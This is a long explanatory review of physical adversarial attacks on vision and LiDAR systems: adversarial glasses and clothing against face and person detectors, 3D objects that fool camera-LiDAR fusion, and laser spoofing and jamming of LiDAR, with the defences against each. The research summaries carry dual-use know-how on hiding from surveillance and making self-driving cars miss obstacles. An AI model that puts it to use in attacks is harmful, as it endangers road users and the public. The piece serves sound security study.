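Dodging worked for everyone, but the success of impersonation depended on the wearer and the target. A confidence threshold, which many real systems use, eliminated the two weakest impersonations. Wearer C fooled the smaller network only with larger frames, which covered 10 per cent of the image instead of about 6. He was the only person in that network's training photographs who wore glasses, and Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him.

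The conditions favoured the attacker. The wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows and kept a neutral expression.

Both networks had to choose one name from a fixed list, so a successful impersonation was always a successful dodge. Many later systems measure how similar two faces are and accept a match above a threshold, so one photograph can match two people. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) found that faces altered for impersonation often matched more than one identity. In black-box tests, someone who passed as another person could therefore still be recognisable as themselves.

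### Tests on current detectors and products

Recent work on person detection has moved from patches to whole outfits. In *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026), the researchers built a camouflage pattern for a shirt and trousers from small interlocking tiles and tested it on detectors up to YOLO26, released this year. For the digital tests, they placed a three-dimensional model of a person in street scenes. Against YOLOv5 they compared the clothes with older designs:

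| Pattern | Share of digital images in which YOLOv5 missed the wearer |
|---|---|
| Random camouflage, not computed | 12.8% |
| Thys's patch | 12.6% |
| Thys's patch repeated over all the clothes | 62.1% |
| AdvCaT, computed camouflage from 2023 | 73.6% |
| AdvTexture from 2022, repeated over all the clothes | 96.9% |
| AdvTiles | 97.5% |

The single patch from 2019 did no better than random camouflage. The paper does not make clear whether the team recomputed the patch for YOLOv5, so it may have failed because it transferred poorly to that model or because it covered too small an area. Area does matter, since the same pattern did much better when it covered all the clothes.

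The new clothes are also less effective at a distance. In a digital comparison, AdvTiles hid the wearer in 95.9 per cent of images at 3 m and 60.8 per cent at 9 m. The rate for random camouflage rose from 16.8 to 32.2 per cent over the same range, because distant people are harder to detect in any clothes, so the computed pattern's advantage shrank from 79 percentage points to 29. With real clothes, the team reports success above 90 per cent at most viewing angles.

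Transfer to other detectors has improved since the first T-shirts but remains uneven. Clothes designed to fool YOLOv8 also fooled FCOS in 97.2 per cent of images, but fooled YOLO26 in 63.2 per cent. The paper highlights these results as examples of good transfer, so they may not be typical.

Results on face recognition products are weaker. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes transfer to unknown commercial systems as a central challenge when the attacker cannot send them trial images. It adds that flat accessories work less well against such systems and that anti-spoofing checks, which look for signs of a fake face, can detect them. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), volunteers tried computed face patterns against recognition models that averaged 99.5 per cent accuracy without the patterns. The patterns moved the median similarity score towards the threshold for a match.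 The paper suggests that this shift might matter more in a search through billions of faces, where different people's scores lie closer together.

*From Pixels to Reality* (2026) reports that its attack was better than earlier ones at dodging commercial recognition services and a real camera. However, its patch appears on a phone screen, which can be brighter than paper and needs no ink.

Clothes that supposedly confuse cameras are on sale. T-shirts printed with fake faces start at €35, according to Digital Trends' *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don't expect an invisibility cloak*. Another brand says that versions of YOLO have classified people wearing its knitwear as animals. The researcher Jennifer Bell told the Guardian that nobody had independently tested these products in real-world conditions.

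### Strength and an ordinary appearance

Like other physical adversarial patterns, worn ones tend to be bold and easy to notice. An attacker can restrict the pattern to colours and shapes that look normal on clothing, but this may rule out the most effective patterns.

Brown's group made its sticker resemble a tie-dyed peace sign, and the disguised version kept much of its effect. According to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), Sharif's group considered its first spectacle frames conspicuous and, in *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), trained an image generator to produce realistic ones. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tries to blend its patch into normal clothing but still lists the patch's appearance as a limitation.

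The YOLOv5 comparison suggests that a less conspicuous pattern can be almost as effective when it covers a whole outfit. AdvCaT, an earlier camouflage design, performed much worse than the more conspicuous AdvTexture, but AdvTiles matched AdvTexture. Camouflage is convenient to imitate because people expect irregular blotches in it. It is still easy to notice in an office, and a guard might notice the clothes even if a detector misses the wearer.

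### Finding and masking the patch

The most direct defence finds the patch and covers or smooths it before the image reaches the detector. Some methods look for areas with unusually abrupt changes or dense detail, which are common in computed patterns, while others train a second network to outline patches. Other defences limit unusually strong signals inside the detector or train it on adversarial examples.

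Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested nine defences on Faster R-CNN. Two people turned in front of a camera in printed shirts and trousers. The researchers computed one outfit against the undefended detector. They computed another jointly against the undefended detector and two defended versions, one using adversarial training and the other limiting internal signals. The figures are shares of images in which the detector missed the wearer:

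| Defence | Outfit computed against the undefended detector | Outfit computed against three detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| Masking dense, abrupt detail (IDBD) | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| Smoothing abrupt changes (LGS) | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Masking and repainting dense detail (Jedi) | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| Outlining patches with a second network (SAC) | 96.1% | 96.1% |
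| Limiting strong internal signals (FNC) | 95.3% | 98.4% |

Adversarial training worked well against the first outfit, which the researchers designed without taking it into account, but much worse against the second, which they designed to defeat it. The second outfit also did far better than the first against IDBD and LGS, although the researchers used neither in designing it, which suggests that the defences share weaknesses. The second outfit's success rate was at least 64.8 per cent against each of the nine defences. Zhang and colleagues did not try to make these clothes look ordinary, so the result does not show that inconspicuous clothes would do as well.

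Patch size was a large part of the problem. Limiting the detector's internal signals protected it from hand-held patches of the usual size, but not from patches one and a half times as wide that the attacker had designed to overcome the defence. For a person whose outline is two and a half times as tall as it is wide, the larger patch covers about 26 per cent of the box around them, up from 12 per cent, and clothes cover even more.

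In digital tests with random, harmless patterns on the clothes, the undefended detector had an average precision of 88.5 per cent. The three methods that smooth or mask abrupt and dense detail changed this by less than one point, but SAC reduced it to 48.5 per cent, probably because it mistook harmless patterns for patches.

Retraining a detector against new patches helps only partly. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) alternated between computing patches against the detector YOLOv10 and training it to resist them. The training helped, but newer patches still lowered the detector's performance more than plain grey patches did.

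### Certified defences

A certified defence guarantees the right answer for a given image against every possible patch up to a stated size, including patches designed with full knowledge of the defence. The best-known method for classifiers is *PatchCleanser* (2021), which covers parts of the image in two rounds:

1. The program makes many copies of the image and covers a different area in each. The areas overlap so that at least one of them hides the whole patch, wherever it is.
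2. If the classifier gives the same answer for all the copies, the program accepts it.
3. If some copies disagree with the majority, the program covers a second area in each of them, trying every position. It accepts a minority answer only if that answer stays the same throughout, and otherwise keeps the majority answer.

To certify a clean test image, the researchers check that the classifier answers correctly with every possible pair of areas covered. If it does, no patch of the stated size can change the final answer. The classifier may answer wrongly on a copy that still contains the patch, but one of the second covers will hide the patch and restore the correct answer, so the wrong answer fails the test in step 3. On the copy whose first cover hides the patch, the classifier answers correctly wherever the second cover is placed.

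Such a defence is measured by its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images it classifies correctly, and its certified accuracy, the share for which it also has a guarantee. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser reached 83.9 per cent clean accuracy and 62.1 per cent certified accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, for a square patch covering 2 per cent of the image. It therefore classified more than one image in five correctly but without a guarantee.

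The guarantee depends on a classifier that can recognise partly covered images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied the original method to two networks for German road signs, with patches of 2.4 per cent. The method certified only 1.7 and 4.8 per cent of the images, because the networks misread partly covered signs. After training on covered signs, the figures rose to 53.5 and 60.0 per cent, while clean accuracy fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. Against actual digital patches, the defended networks were right 80.9 and 85.7 per cent of the time. The certified rates are lower because a certificate has to allow for the worst possible patch. The evaluation ran the classifier 666 times per image, which is a lot of computation for a moving car.

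It is easier to guarantee that a system will detect an attack than that it will recover the right answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes a method that only gives warnings, and it could certify almost every image it classified correctly. An attacker could still use a patch to trigger warnings and leave the system without a usable answer.

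These guarantees do not cover most of the worn patterns described here. *CertMask* (2025), for example, tests square patches of 1 to 3 per cent of the image on ImageNet. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a 2 per cent patch is about 32 pixels wide. Sharif's spectacle frames covered about 6.5 per cent of an image that size and stretched across the eyes, so a rectangular mask large enough to hide them would also hide much of the face. *DetectorGuard* (2021) extends provable protection to detectors and hiding attacks, but again only for patches confined to a small area. Masking a full outfit would leave a detector with little more than the wearer's head, hands and feet.

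## Three-dimensional objects that fool cameras and LiDAR together

A flat print affects a camera only while its front is in view. An adversarial object is a three-dimensional object whose shape, material or placement causes errors in a perception system, and it can work from many angles. Its shape also changes what a LiDAR records, which printed colours barely affect. These objects are therefore a good test of sensor fusion, which many engineers regard as a defence because an attack on the camera leaves the LiDAR working.

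### The turtle labelled as a rifle

For the 3D-printed turtle, Athalye and colleagues left the shape alone and computed only the texture, the pattern of colours on its surface. They used expectation over transformation, and each transformation was now a rendering of the whole object. A program put the turtle in a random pose, distance and light and drew the picture a camera would take. For any one pose, the picture depends on the texture in a simple way:

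$$\text{rendered image} = Mx + b$$

Here *x* is the texture, *M* records which part of the texture each pixel shows, and *b* contains everything else, such as the background. The program could therefore calculate directly how changing a colour would alter the image. It needed a new *M* and *b* for every pose, because turning the turtle brings other parts of its surface into view.

In simulation, the team computed textures for 10 objects with 20 randomly chosen wrong classes each, and tested every texture in 100 random poses. On average, the classifier chose the attacker's class in 83.4 per cent of views and the correct one in 1.1 per cent. The researchers then printed two of the objects in colour and took 100 photographs of each from many sides:

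| Printed object | Attacker's class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% (rifle) | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% (espresso) | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised ordinary prints of both objects every time. Many of the other wrong answers were close to the attacker's choice, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle.

Unlike a flat print, a solid object always has much of its surface hidden, and the visible part changes as the viewer moves. The turtle's texture misled a classifier despite these changes too. However, as with the first stop-sign stickers, the classifier did not have to find the object, and the simulated camera distance varied by only a fifth.

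### Why shape matters to a LiDAR

Repainting an object does not change how long a laser pulse takes to return from it, so the LiDAR's points stay where they were. Paint can change how strongly the surface reflects the pulse, and some detectors use both the strength of the reflection and the position of each point. Even so, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) judge in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that stickers and paint barely affect the point cloud.

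Changing an object's shape moves the LiDAR points on its surface, so if part of the surface comes 2 cm closer, its points do too. A LiDAR also records few points on an object compared with a camera's pixels. If neighbouring beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically, they land 7 cm apart at 10 m and 21 cm apart at 30 m. A cone 1 m high then gets about 14 rows of points at 10 m and 5 at 30 m, so moving a few points can change its apparent outline considerably.

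An object's material also affects what LiDAR records. A mirror reflects the pulse in another direction, so the LiDAR may record nothing at the mirror's surface or place a point somewhere behind it. *MirrorGuard* (2026) proposes a defence against attacks that use mirrors.

*Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) reports an early test of a printed object with a computed shape. The LiDAR software of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, missed the object in all 36 frames taken from a moving car. It also missed an ordinary box in 6 of 18 frames.

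### Hiding a car with something on its roof

An object can also hide something larger than itself. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) computed a shape that makes a detector miss the car carrying it on its roof. They started with a rounded body less than 1.5 metres across, simulated the LiDAR beams that would hit it on cars in the KITTI recordings, and changed its surface to lower the detector's confidence in the car underneath. They used one shape for all the cars, so an attacker would not need to know the scene in advance. The unaltered body, which was just as large, had little effect.

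The result depended heavily on the detector:

| LiDAR detector | Cars hidden by the shape computed against it |
|---|---|
| PIXOR, using the density of points | 80.9% |
| PIXOR, using only whether a cell contains a point | 77.3% |
| PointPillars | 57.5% |
| PointRCNN | 32.3% |

The attack almost never worked on PointRCNN at close range. This detector starts a separate search for a car from every LiDAR point, and Tu and colleagues suspect that the many points on a nearby car make it hard to suppress all the searches.

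The figures also depend on a strict definition of detection. The researchers counted a car as found only if, seen from above, the area shared by the detector's box and the car's true box exceeded 70 per cent of their combined area. A detector that noticed a car but drew its box badly could therefore count as fooled, even though a driving system might brake for that box.

The shapes transferred unevenly between detectors. The shape made to fool PointPillars hid 54.9 per cent of cars from PIXOR, but the shape made to fool PIXOR hid only 8.2 per cent from PointPillars. Even two copies of PIXOR that differed only in the random numbers used for training did not share all their errors.

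Ordinary cargo caused some of the same failures. An unmodified couch on the roof hid 23.3 per cent of cars from PIXOR, and a canoe hid 26.9 per cent. Changing their surfaces by up to 3 cm and choosing their position raised these figures to 68.6 and 59.5 per cent. PIXOR was probably vulnerable partly because its training data included few loaded roofs. Training it with random shapes on car roofs cut the success rate of a newly computed object from 77.3 to 14.4 per cent without reducing ordinary accuracy. All these tests took place in simulation.

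### Ordinary objects in the right places

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?*, looked for places near a car where any object that reflects the laser would make the detector miss the car, so they did not need to compute a shape for the object. Their program added random points around the car, kept the sets that lowered the detector's confidence most, and removed points from those sets to find which ones mattered. It needed only the detector's outputs but had to query the detector many times.

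With small random clusters of points in the chosen places, PIXOR missed the car in up to 93 per cent of 200 KITTI frames. More than half the frames needed no more than two places. Zhu and colleagues also recomputed Tu's rooftop attack for the same frames to compare how much error each attack tolerated:

| Change after the computation | Computed rooftop shape | Ordinary objects in computed places |
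|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 82% |
| Objects moved by 15 cm | 43% | 78% |
| Shape distorted by 10 cm | 48% | 82% |

Extra points harmed detection most when they lay around the edges of the car, which suggests that they distort the outline the detector relies on. Points in some other places made the detector slightly more confident.

In a road test, the team hovered two drones near a car and drove a vehicle with a LiDAR towards it at about 2 m/s (7 km/h) from three directions. The detector missed the car in 88.5 per cent of 801 frames, although each drone produced only three to five LiDAR points. The attack's success rate was between 97 and 100 per cent at 25 to 30 m and about 80 per cent at 5 to 10 m, where the car returned more points.

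Position evidently mattered more than shape in this experiment, but the drones' positions had to suit a particular car. The researchers first recorded the same surroundings from several directions and distances, then computed where the drones should be. They also recorded the test frames from a slow drive and checked the detector's output afterwards, so the experiment shows little about how a vehicle would have reacted.

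### One shape against both sensors

The objects described above were designed to fool a LiDAR alone. Fusion relies on at least one sensor still giving the right answer, so Cao and colleagues tried to fool the camera and the LiDAR with a single object. They took a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moved the corners of the small triangles that make up its surface. They left its colours unchanged to keep it inconspicuous and avoid the usual printing errors.

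Their objective, slightly shortened, is

$$\min_{S^a}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\mathcal{L}_a(t(S^a)) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_r(S^a, S)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta(S^a, S) \le \epsilon$$

*S* is the ordinary object and *S<sup>a</sup>* the altered one. *L<sub>a</sub>* is the sum of the camera and LiDAR networks' confidence scores for detecting the object. *L<sub>r</sub>* penalises rough surfaces, which are hard to print, and any part that would lie below the road. λ sets the weight of that penalty, and ε limits how far each corner may move. As with the turtle, the program averages over transformations *t*, which here are random turns and shifts of the object on the road.

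The calculation of *L<sub>a</sub>* links the two sensors:

1. The program puts the current shape into a recorded road scene. It simulates the LiDAR points and the camera image that the shape would produce, using the sensors' real positions on the car so that the two agree.
2. It prepares the points and the image as the driving software would, and runs both networks.
3. It adds the two confidence scores and works out how moving each corner of the shape would change the total.
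4. It moves the corners slightly in the direction that lowers the total, within the limit ε, and starts again.

The second step is difficult because driving software often divides the space around the car into cells and gives the network a summary of each, such as the number of points inside. Moving a point slightly usually leaves these counts unchanged, but occasionally it puts the point in a different cell and the counts jump. The program therefore cannot calculate which direction of movement would help.

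Cao and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no answer to whether a point lies in a cell with a share that changes smoothly as the point moves. In their example, the cells are cubes with sides of length 1, and a point lies 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 from the centre of its cell along the three axes. Simple interpolation gives that cell a share of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 and divides the rest among its neighbours, although the correct share is 1. A steeper curve brought the share almost to 1 and still let the program calculate which way to change the object's shape.

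The researchers tested the shapes on two LiDAR networks from Apollo, combined with either Apollo's camera network or YOLO v3. They put each object 7 m ahead of the car in 100 KITTI scenes where the system had detected the ordinary version. An attack succeeded only if both networks missed the altered object. Attacks with the cone and a bench succeeded in all 100 scenes, and those with a child's toy car succeeded in 91 to 97, depending on the networks.

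Random dents of about the same size made both networks miss the cone in only 8 per cent of scenes, so damage alone does not explain the result. A search that did not use the calculated directions succeeded in 9 per cent of scenes, even after trying twice as many shapes.

The cone's corners moved by 3.3 to 3.5 cm on average, almost the full distance allowed. The limit was 2 cm along each of three directions, or about 3.5 cm in total. With half that limit the attack still succeeded in 93 per cent of scenes, and with a quarter of it in 76 per cent. In a survey of 105 people, the altered cone seemed as innocent as the ordinary one.

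The attack also transferred between combinations of networks about 75 per cent of the time. This rate is less impressive because the four combinations came from only two LiDAR networks and two camera networks, so many pairs of combinations had one network in common.

### Tests with printed objects and a simulated car

The team had a car with a LiDAR early in the project but later lost access to it. The road test therefore used no camera, and the test with both sensors took place on a model road at 1:6.67 scale.

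| Test | Sensors | Ordinary object detected | Altered object detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, 75 cm cube | LiDAR | 84 of 99 frames | 1 of 108 frames |
| Model road, small cone | Camera and LiDAR | 19 of 20 positions | 2 of 20 positions |
| Model road, same cone with an older LiDAR network | Camera and LiDAR | 16 of 20 positions | 3 of 20 positions |
| Driving simulator, cone | Simulated camera and LiDAR | 100 of 100 runs | 0 of 100 runs |

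The road test gave a clear result for the LiDAR, but it used a different object and an older network than the main tests. The evidence for both sensors comes from 20 positions. The attack succeeded at 18 of them, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 68 to 99 per cent. The positions were also close together, in the area where the system detected the ordinary cone most reliably.

At full scale, the cone on the model road would be 3 to 3.5 m from the sensors. By the team's figures, a car at 25 mph (40 km/h) needs 7 m to brake, so it would have to detect a real cone much earlier. But the scaling made the test harder in one respect, because it also enlarges the LiDAR's measuring errors. An error of 1 cm on the model becomes 6.7 cm at full size.

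In simulation, Apollo drove a car at 30 km/h along a single lane with the cone in the middle. It always stopped for the ordinary cone and always hit the altered one, because both networks missed the altered cone in every frame of the approach. The 100 runs show that the failure was repeatable, but they used the same cone on the same road.

These experiments cover printing, both sensors and the vehicle's reaction, but no single experiment combines all three. Other groups have also had trouble reproducing attacks with objects. In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blame inconsistent set-ups and hardware differences. They published a common test procedure and used it to transfer simulated attacks to a physical LiDAR.

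### What fusion protects against

Whether fusion stops an attack on one sensor depends on how the system combines the sensors. In late fusion, each sensor's software produces its own list of objects, and a further step compares the lists. Two simple rules show the difficulty:

| When the system reports an object | To hide a real object, the attacker must fool | To create a false object, the attacker must fool |
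|---|---|---|
| When either sensor detects it | Both sensors | One sensor |
| Only when both sensors detect it | One sensor | Both sensors |

When a system combines a camera with LiDAR, a rule that makes real objects harder to hide also makes false objects easier to introduce. For example, if the system accepts a LiDAR detection by itself, a patch that hides a pedestrian from the camera should fail, but the system would also brake for false points that only the LiDAR records. Real systems use more elaborate rules and may give more weight to one sensor for certain objects, but they still need a way to handle disagreements between the sensors.

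This choice does not arise with Cao's object because neither sensor detects it. Comparing the two sensors' lists of detections cannot recover an object that is missing from both. This disproves the assumption that one sensor will always remain reliable. Fusion is still useful, though, because an attacker who might have printed a sticker now needs a shape that fools two networks at once.

Some systems combine the sensors too early for either rule to apply. F-PointNet, one of the detectors that Zhu and colleagues attacked, first finds a car in the camera image and then looks for its exact position among the LiDAR points in that direction. The added points alone made it miss the car in 89 per cent of 100 frames, compared with 71 per cent for VoxelNet and 74 per cent for PointPillars, which use only LiDAR. The camera image narrowed the search, but F-PointNet still needed the LiDAR points to locate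 the car.

The same design should also be open to an attack on the camera alone. If a patch keeps the first stage from finding the car, the second stage has no region to search, however clear the LiDAR points are. The attack therefore does not require an error in the LiDAR network.

Early fusion combines camera and LiDAR data before detecting objects. In the common form described in *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026), the software projects each LiDAR point onto the camera image and attaches the image features found there to the point. An attack on the camera alone can therefore alter the information attached to accurate LiDAR points. The damage depends on how heavily the trained network relies on each sensor, which a diagram of the system does not show. Khan and Hasan also mention earlier attacks that manipulated one sensor specifically to disrupt the fused result.

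Their own experiment extends the single demonstration by Khan and colleagues to 400 KITTI scenes. They added false objects to these scenes by copying cars and pedestrians from other recordings. Each copy appeared at matching positions in the image and the LiDAR points, 20 to 40 m ahead. The detector reported 176 of 200 cars and 166 of 200 pedestrians, or 85.5 per cent overall.

The high rate is unsurprising because a detector should recognise a faithful copy of a real car. The result confirms that agreement between sensors does not prove that an object exists, but it does not show how much the image and the points each contributed. Producing such a copy in the physical world is the hard part. The experiment used no projector or laser, and a real attacker would have to make both sensors record the false object in the same place within about a tenth of a second, while the car is moving. Creating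 false LiDAR points with lasers also has limits.

More sensors could help defend against these attacks. If a system with three sensors accepts whatever two of them agree on, an attacker has to fool two sensors to hide an object or create one. Cao and colleagues suggest adding radar, or more cameras and LiDARs that view the scene from different positions, but warn that an object's shape also affects radar. According to Khan and colleagues, another group has since used objects to interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar together. An extra sensor therefore helps only if the same object does not fool it too.

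Adding altered benches to the training data of the camera network YOLO v3 reduced the success of Cao's attack on the combined system to 69 per cent, and smoothing the sensor data reduced it to 66 per cent for the cone. Neither measure reduced the detection of ordinary objects. The researchers did not adapt the attack to the smoothing, so an attacker who did might succeed more often. They also tested only systems that combine the sensors by fixed rules, not ones that learn how to combine them.

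### From a missed object to a collision

An attack on a moving vehicle has to work over many successive scans, because the vehicle's software tracks objects from one scan to the next. Zhu's drones hid the target car in about 96 per cent of frames beyond 15 m. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h and scanning ten times a second makes about 11 LiDAR scans as it approaches from 30 m to 15 m. If the scans were independent, the attack would hide the car in all 11 in about 64 per cent of approaches. One detection might not be enough to make the vehicle brake, but several could start a track that survives later misses.

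Real scans, however, are correlated, like successive camera frames. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) cites earlier findings that such errors persist over time and look plausible to the rest of the system. Tracking cannot help if the sensors never detect the object, as in Cao's simulator. Detections in the last few metres don't help much at speed either, because a car braking at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h needs about 12 m to stop, even if it reacts at once.

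A separate emergency brake could still prevent the collision. The simulated Apollo received camera and LiDAR data, so its 100 collisions do not show what a radar-based brake would have done. Cao and colleagues reply that such brakes often fail, but the 60 per cent figure they cite comes from a news report about emergency braking for pedestrians. A metal car under a rooftop object should reflect radar well, but a printed plastic cone might reflect it as weakly as the cardboard boxes in Sato's lane-centring test, where the emergency brake never engaged.

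The consequences also depend on what the system misses. Driving into a light plastic cone would do little damage, whereas Tu's and Zhu's attacks hide an entire car. They require an object on the car's roof or drones that stay beside it. Cao's object has to stand in the lane, where other drivers may hit or remove it, and tests of different approaches to it placed it no more than 10 cm to the side of the lane's centre.

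Making the object is also harder than printing a sticker. Cao's laboratory could not afford to print its metre-high cone at full size because that would have required an industrial printer. The main attack assumed that the attacker fully knew both networks and had recordings of the road where the object would stand. It was computed for Apollo versions from 2021 or earlier.

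## Laser pulses aimed at LiDAR

An attacker with a laser can change a LiDAR's point cloud without putting any object on the road. The detector then receives measurements that already contain the error.

### How delay becomes distance

A LiDAR calculates distance from the delay between an infrared pulse and its echo:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{c \times t}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* the delay. The division by two is there because the light travels out and back. Each nanosecond of delay therefore stands for 15 cm, and 100 nanoseconds for 15 m. A sensor with a range of 100 m has to listen for about 667 nanoseconds after each pulse.

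A basic LiDAR sensor cannot distinguish its own returning pulses from those sent by another laser. Its receiver responds to any pulse of the right wavelength that arrives during its detection window, and if several arrive, it generally keeps one of the strongest. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* that a direct laser beam is typically stronger than light scattered back from an object. The sensor places the resulting false point in the direction it was measuring at that moment, at a distance calculated from the pulse's arrival time.

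The simplest attack is a relay, in which the attacker answers each of the sensor's pulses with another. If the attacker is 10 m away, the sensor's pulse takes 33 nanoseconds to arrive and an instant reply takes another 33 to return, so the false point appears at 10 m, or farther away if the attacker waits. To place a false point at 5 m, the attacker would have to send a pulse just as the sensor fires, so that it arrives 33 nanoseconds later. The sensor's pulse would not have reached the attacker by then, so the attacker has to predict it. Dangerous false obstacles are close ones, so most attacks of this kind depend on a sensor that fires in a regular, known pattern.

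Laser attacks can have three effects:

- Injection adds false points, usually in the shape of a vehicle or a wall. It is an appearing attack.
- Removal makes a real object's points disappear, which is a hiding attack. In the precisely timed version, the false pulses move each point far away, or so close to the sensor that the system ignores it.
- Jamming floods the receiver with pulses regardless of the sensor's timing, so the measured distances become random. It can also serve as a removal attack, because a detector cannot recognise a pedestrian whose points are scattered all over the scene.

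*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2026) describes jamming as easy to carry out but usually easy to notice, because it abruptly changes the density of points. Injection is harder to notice, but the attacker has to aim precisely, match the sensor's timing and keep the beam on the sensor throughout.

### False points that fooled nobody

Petit and colleagues demonstrated a relay attack from 1 m away in 2015. In 2017, in *Illusion and Dazzle*, Shin, Kim and colleagues attacked a Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating LiDAR with 16 lasers. They produced false points closer to the sensor than the attacker was, and also blinded the sensor by saturating it. According to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020), the team also proposed defences including sensors with overlapping views, pulses sent in random directions and pulses with randomised waveforms, but acknowledged that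 these had drawbacks.

False points in a point cloud are a threat only if the driving software detects them as an obstacle. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tested this with Baidu's Apollo system in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. They repeated Shin's attack on a VLP-16, using a false wall and other shapes at various angles to try to make Apollo detect an obstacle about 5 m ahead of the car. Apollo never did, probably because the false points spanned only 8 degrees horizontally. At 5 m that is about 70 cm, less than half the width of a car.

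The researchers therefore computed an arrangement of the points that would fool the network. Apollo's network received eight values summarising the points in each of 512 by 512 cells around the car. It estimated how likely each cell was to belong to an obstacle, and the software grouped high-scoring cells into objects. In slightly simplified form, the attacker's problem is

$$\min_{T' \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(x \oplus \Phi(T');\, \mathcal{M}\big)$$

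*T′* is a set of false points, and 𝒜 contains every such set the laser can produce, which the team measured on the real sensor. Φ converts points into cell values, *x* holds the cell values of the real scene, and ⊕ merges the false and real values. 𝓛 is small when the network 𝓜 detects an obstacle at the chosen place.

Following the gradient, as is done to compute a printed patch, succeeded only 30 per cent of the time. The search tended to stop at arrangements that no small change could improve, although much better ones existed. Sampling widely separated arrangements first, then refining them, raised the success rate to about 75 per cent.

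That figure is for an attacker with full knowledge of the network, and it comes from merging modelled points with recorded scenes. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacle made a moving car brake hard and kept a car that was waiting at a red light from ever setting off.

### Sixty points that look like a car

In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) computed 20 arrangements that fooled a later version of Apollo. None of them fooled PointPillars or PointRCNN, two detectors whose designs differ from Apollo's.

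In Cao's attack, about 60 false points were enough to make the detector report a car just ahead, where a real one would return around 2,000. Sun and colleagues traced this to occlusion. When one car is behind another, the front car blocks most of the laser beams, so the LiDAR records only a few points on the car at the back. Detectors learn from such examples that a few points can be a car, but not that this makes sense only if something is in front of it.

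An attacker can exploit this without knowing anything about the detector. The researchers took a computer model of a car, simulated the few points a LiDAR would record if the car were partly hidden, and placed those points in open space 5 to 8 m ahead. When they added 60 points to each of about 15,000 recorded KITTI scenes, the attack succeeded around 80 per cent of the time on average against all three designs. They could reliably produce up to 200 points on a real VLP-16, so 60 was realistic, but the success rates again came from merged data.

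The same physical rule provides a defence. A real car blocks laser beams, so the box that a detector draws around it should contain little open space and have few points directly behind it. Sun and colleagues wrote a program, CARLO, that checks both and needs no change to the detector. CARLO reduced the attack's mean success rate to 5.5 per cent. A new detector design that also uses a view of the scene from the sensor's position, where such gaps are visible, reduced it to 2.3 per cent.

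Both defences look for signs that a false car has too few points. Jin and colleagues weakened that premise in 2023 with PLA-LiDAR, which replays recorded echoes of real objects. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) reports that PLA-LiDAR can inject up to 4,200 false points, more than a real car returns at close range, and that it caused false detections in 51 to 98 per cent of attempts against two detectors, PointPillars and SECOND. A dense false car should block the view behind it much as a real one does, which would leave CARLO fewer signs to detect.

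### The frustum attack and point removal

Hallyburton and colleagues designed the frustum attack to get past fusion systems that reject a car detected only by the LiDAR. A camera image shows an object's direction but gives little information about its distance. The box that a camera detector draws around a car therefore corresponds to a frustum, a long region of space shaped like a pyramid with its tip cut off, which widens away from the camera. The attacker picks a real car and adds false LiDAR points inside its frustum, closer or farther away than the car. The camera also detects a car in that direction, so the two sensors seem to agree, and the fusion system can place the car at the wrong distance.

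Removal attacks erase an object's points from the LiDAR data so that the detector cannot find it. In 2023 Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues did this by timing laser pulses so that the sensor recorded very short distances, which systems filter out.

All of this early work was tested at short range. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, NDSS 2025) lists the physical tests that preceded its own. Hallyburton's group used a stationary sensor no more than 5 m away. The longest range was 15 m, in the PLA-LiDAR tests, where attacker and target moved in parallel and a person aimed the laser by hand. No target approached at more than 5 km/h, and none was controlled by driving software.

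### Nine sensors instead of one

Most of these studies also relied on a single sensor, the VLP-16 from 2016. Takami Sato and Alfred Chen, who had both worked on the Dirty Road patch, joined Kentaro Yoshioka's group at Keio University in Japan to find out whether the results held for other sensors. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) measured attacks on nine LiDARs from two generations and on three types of detector.

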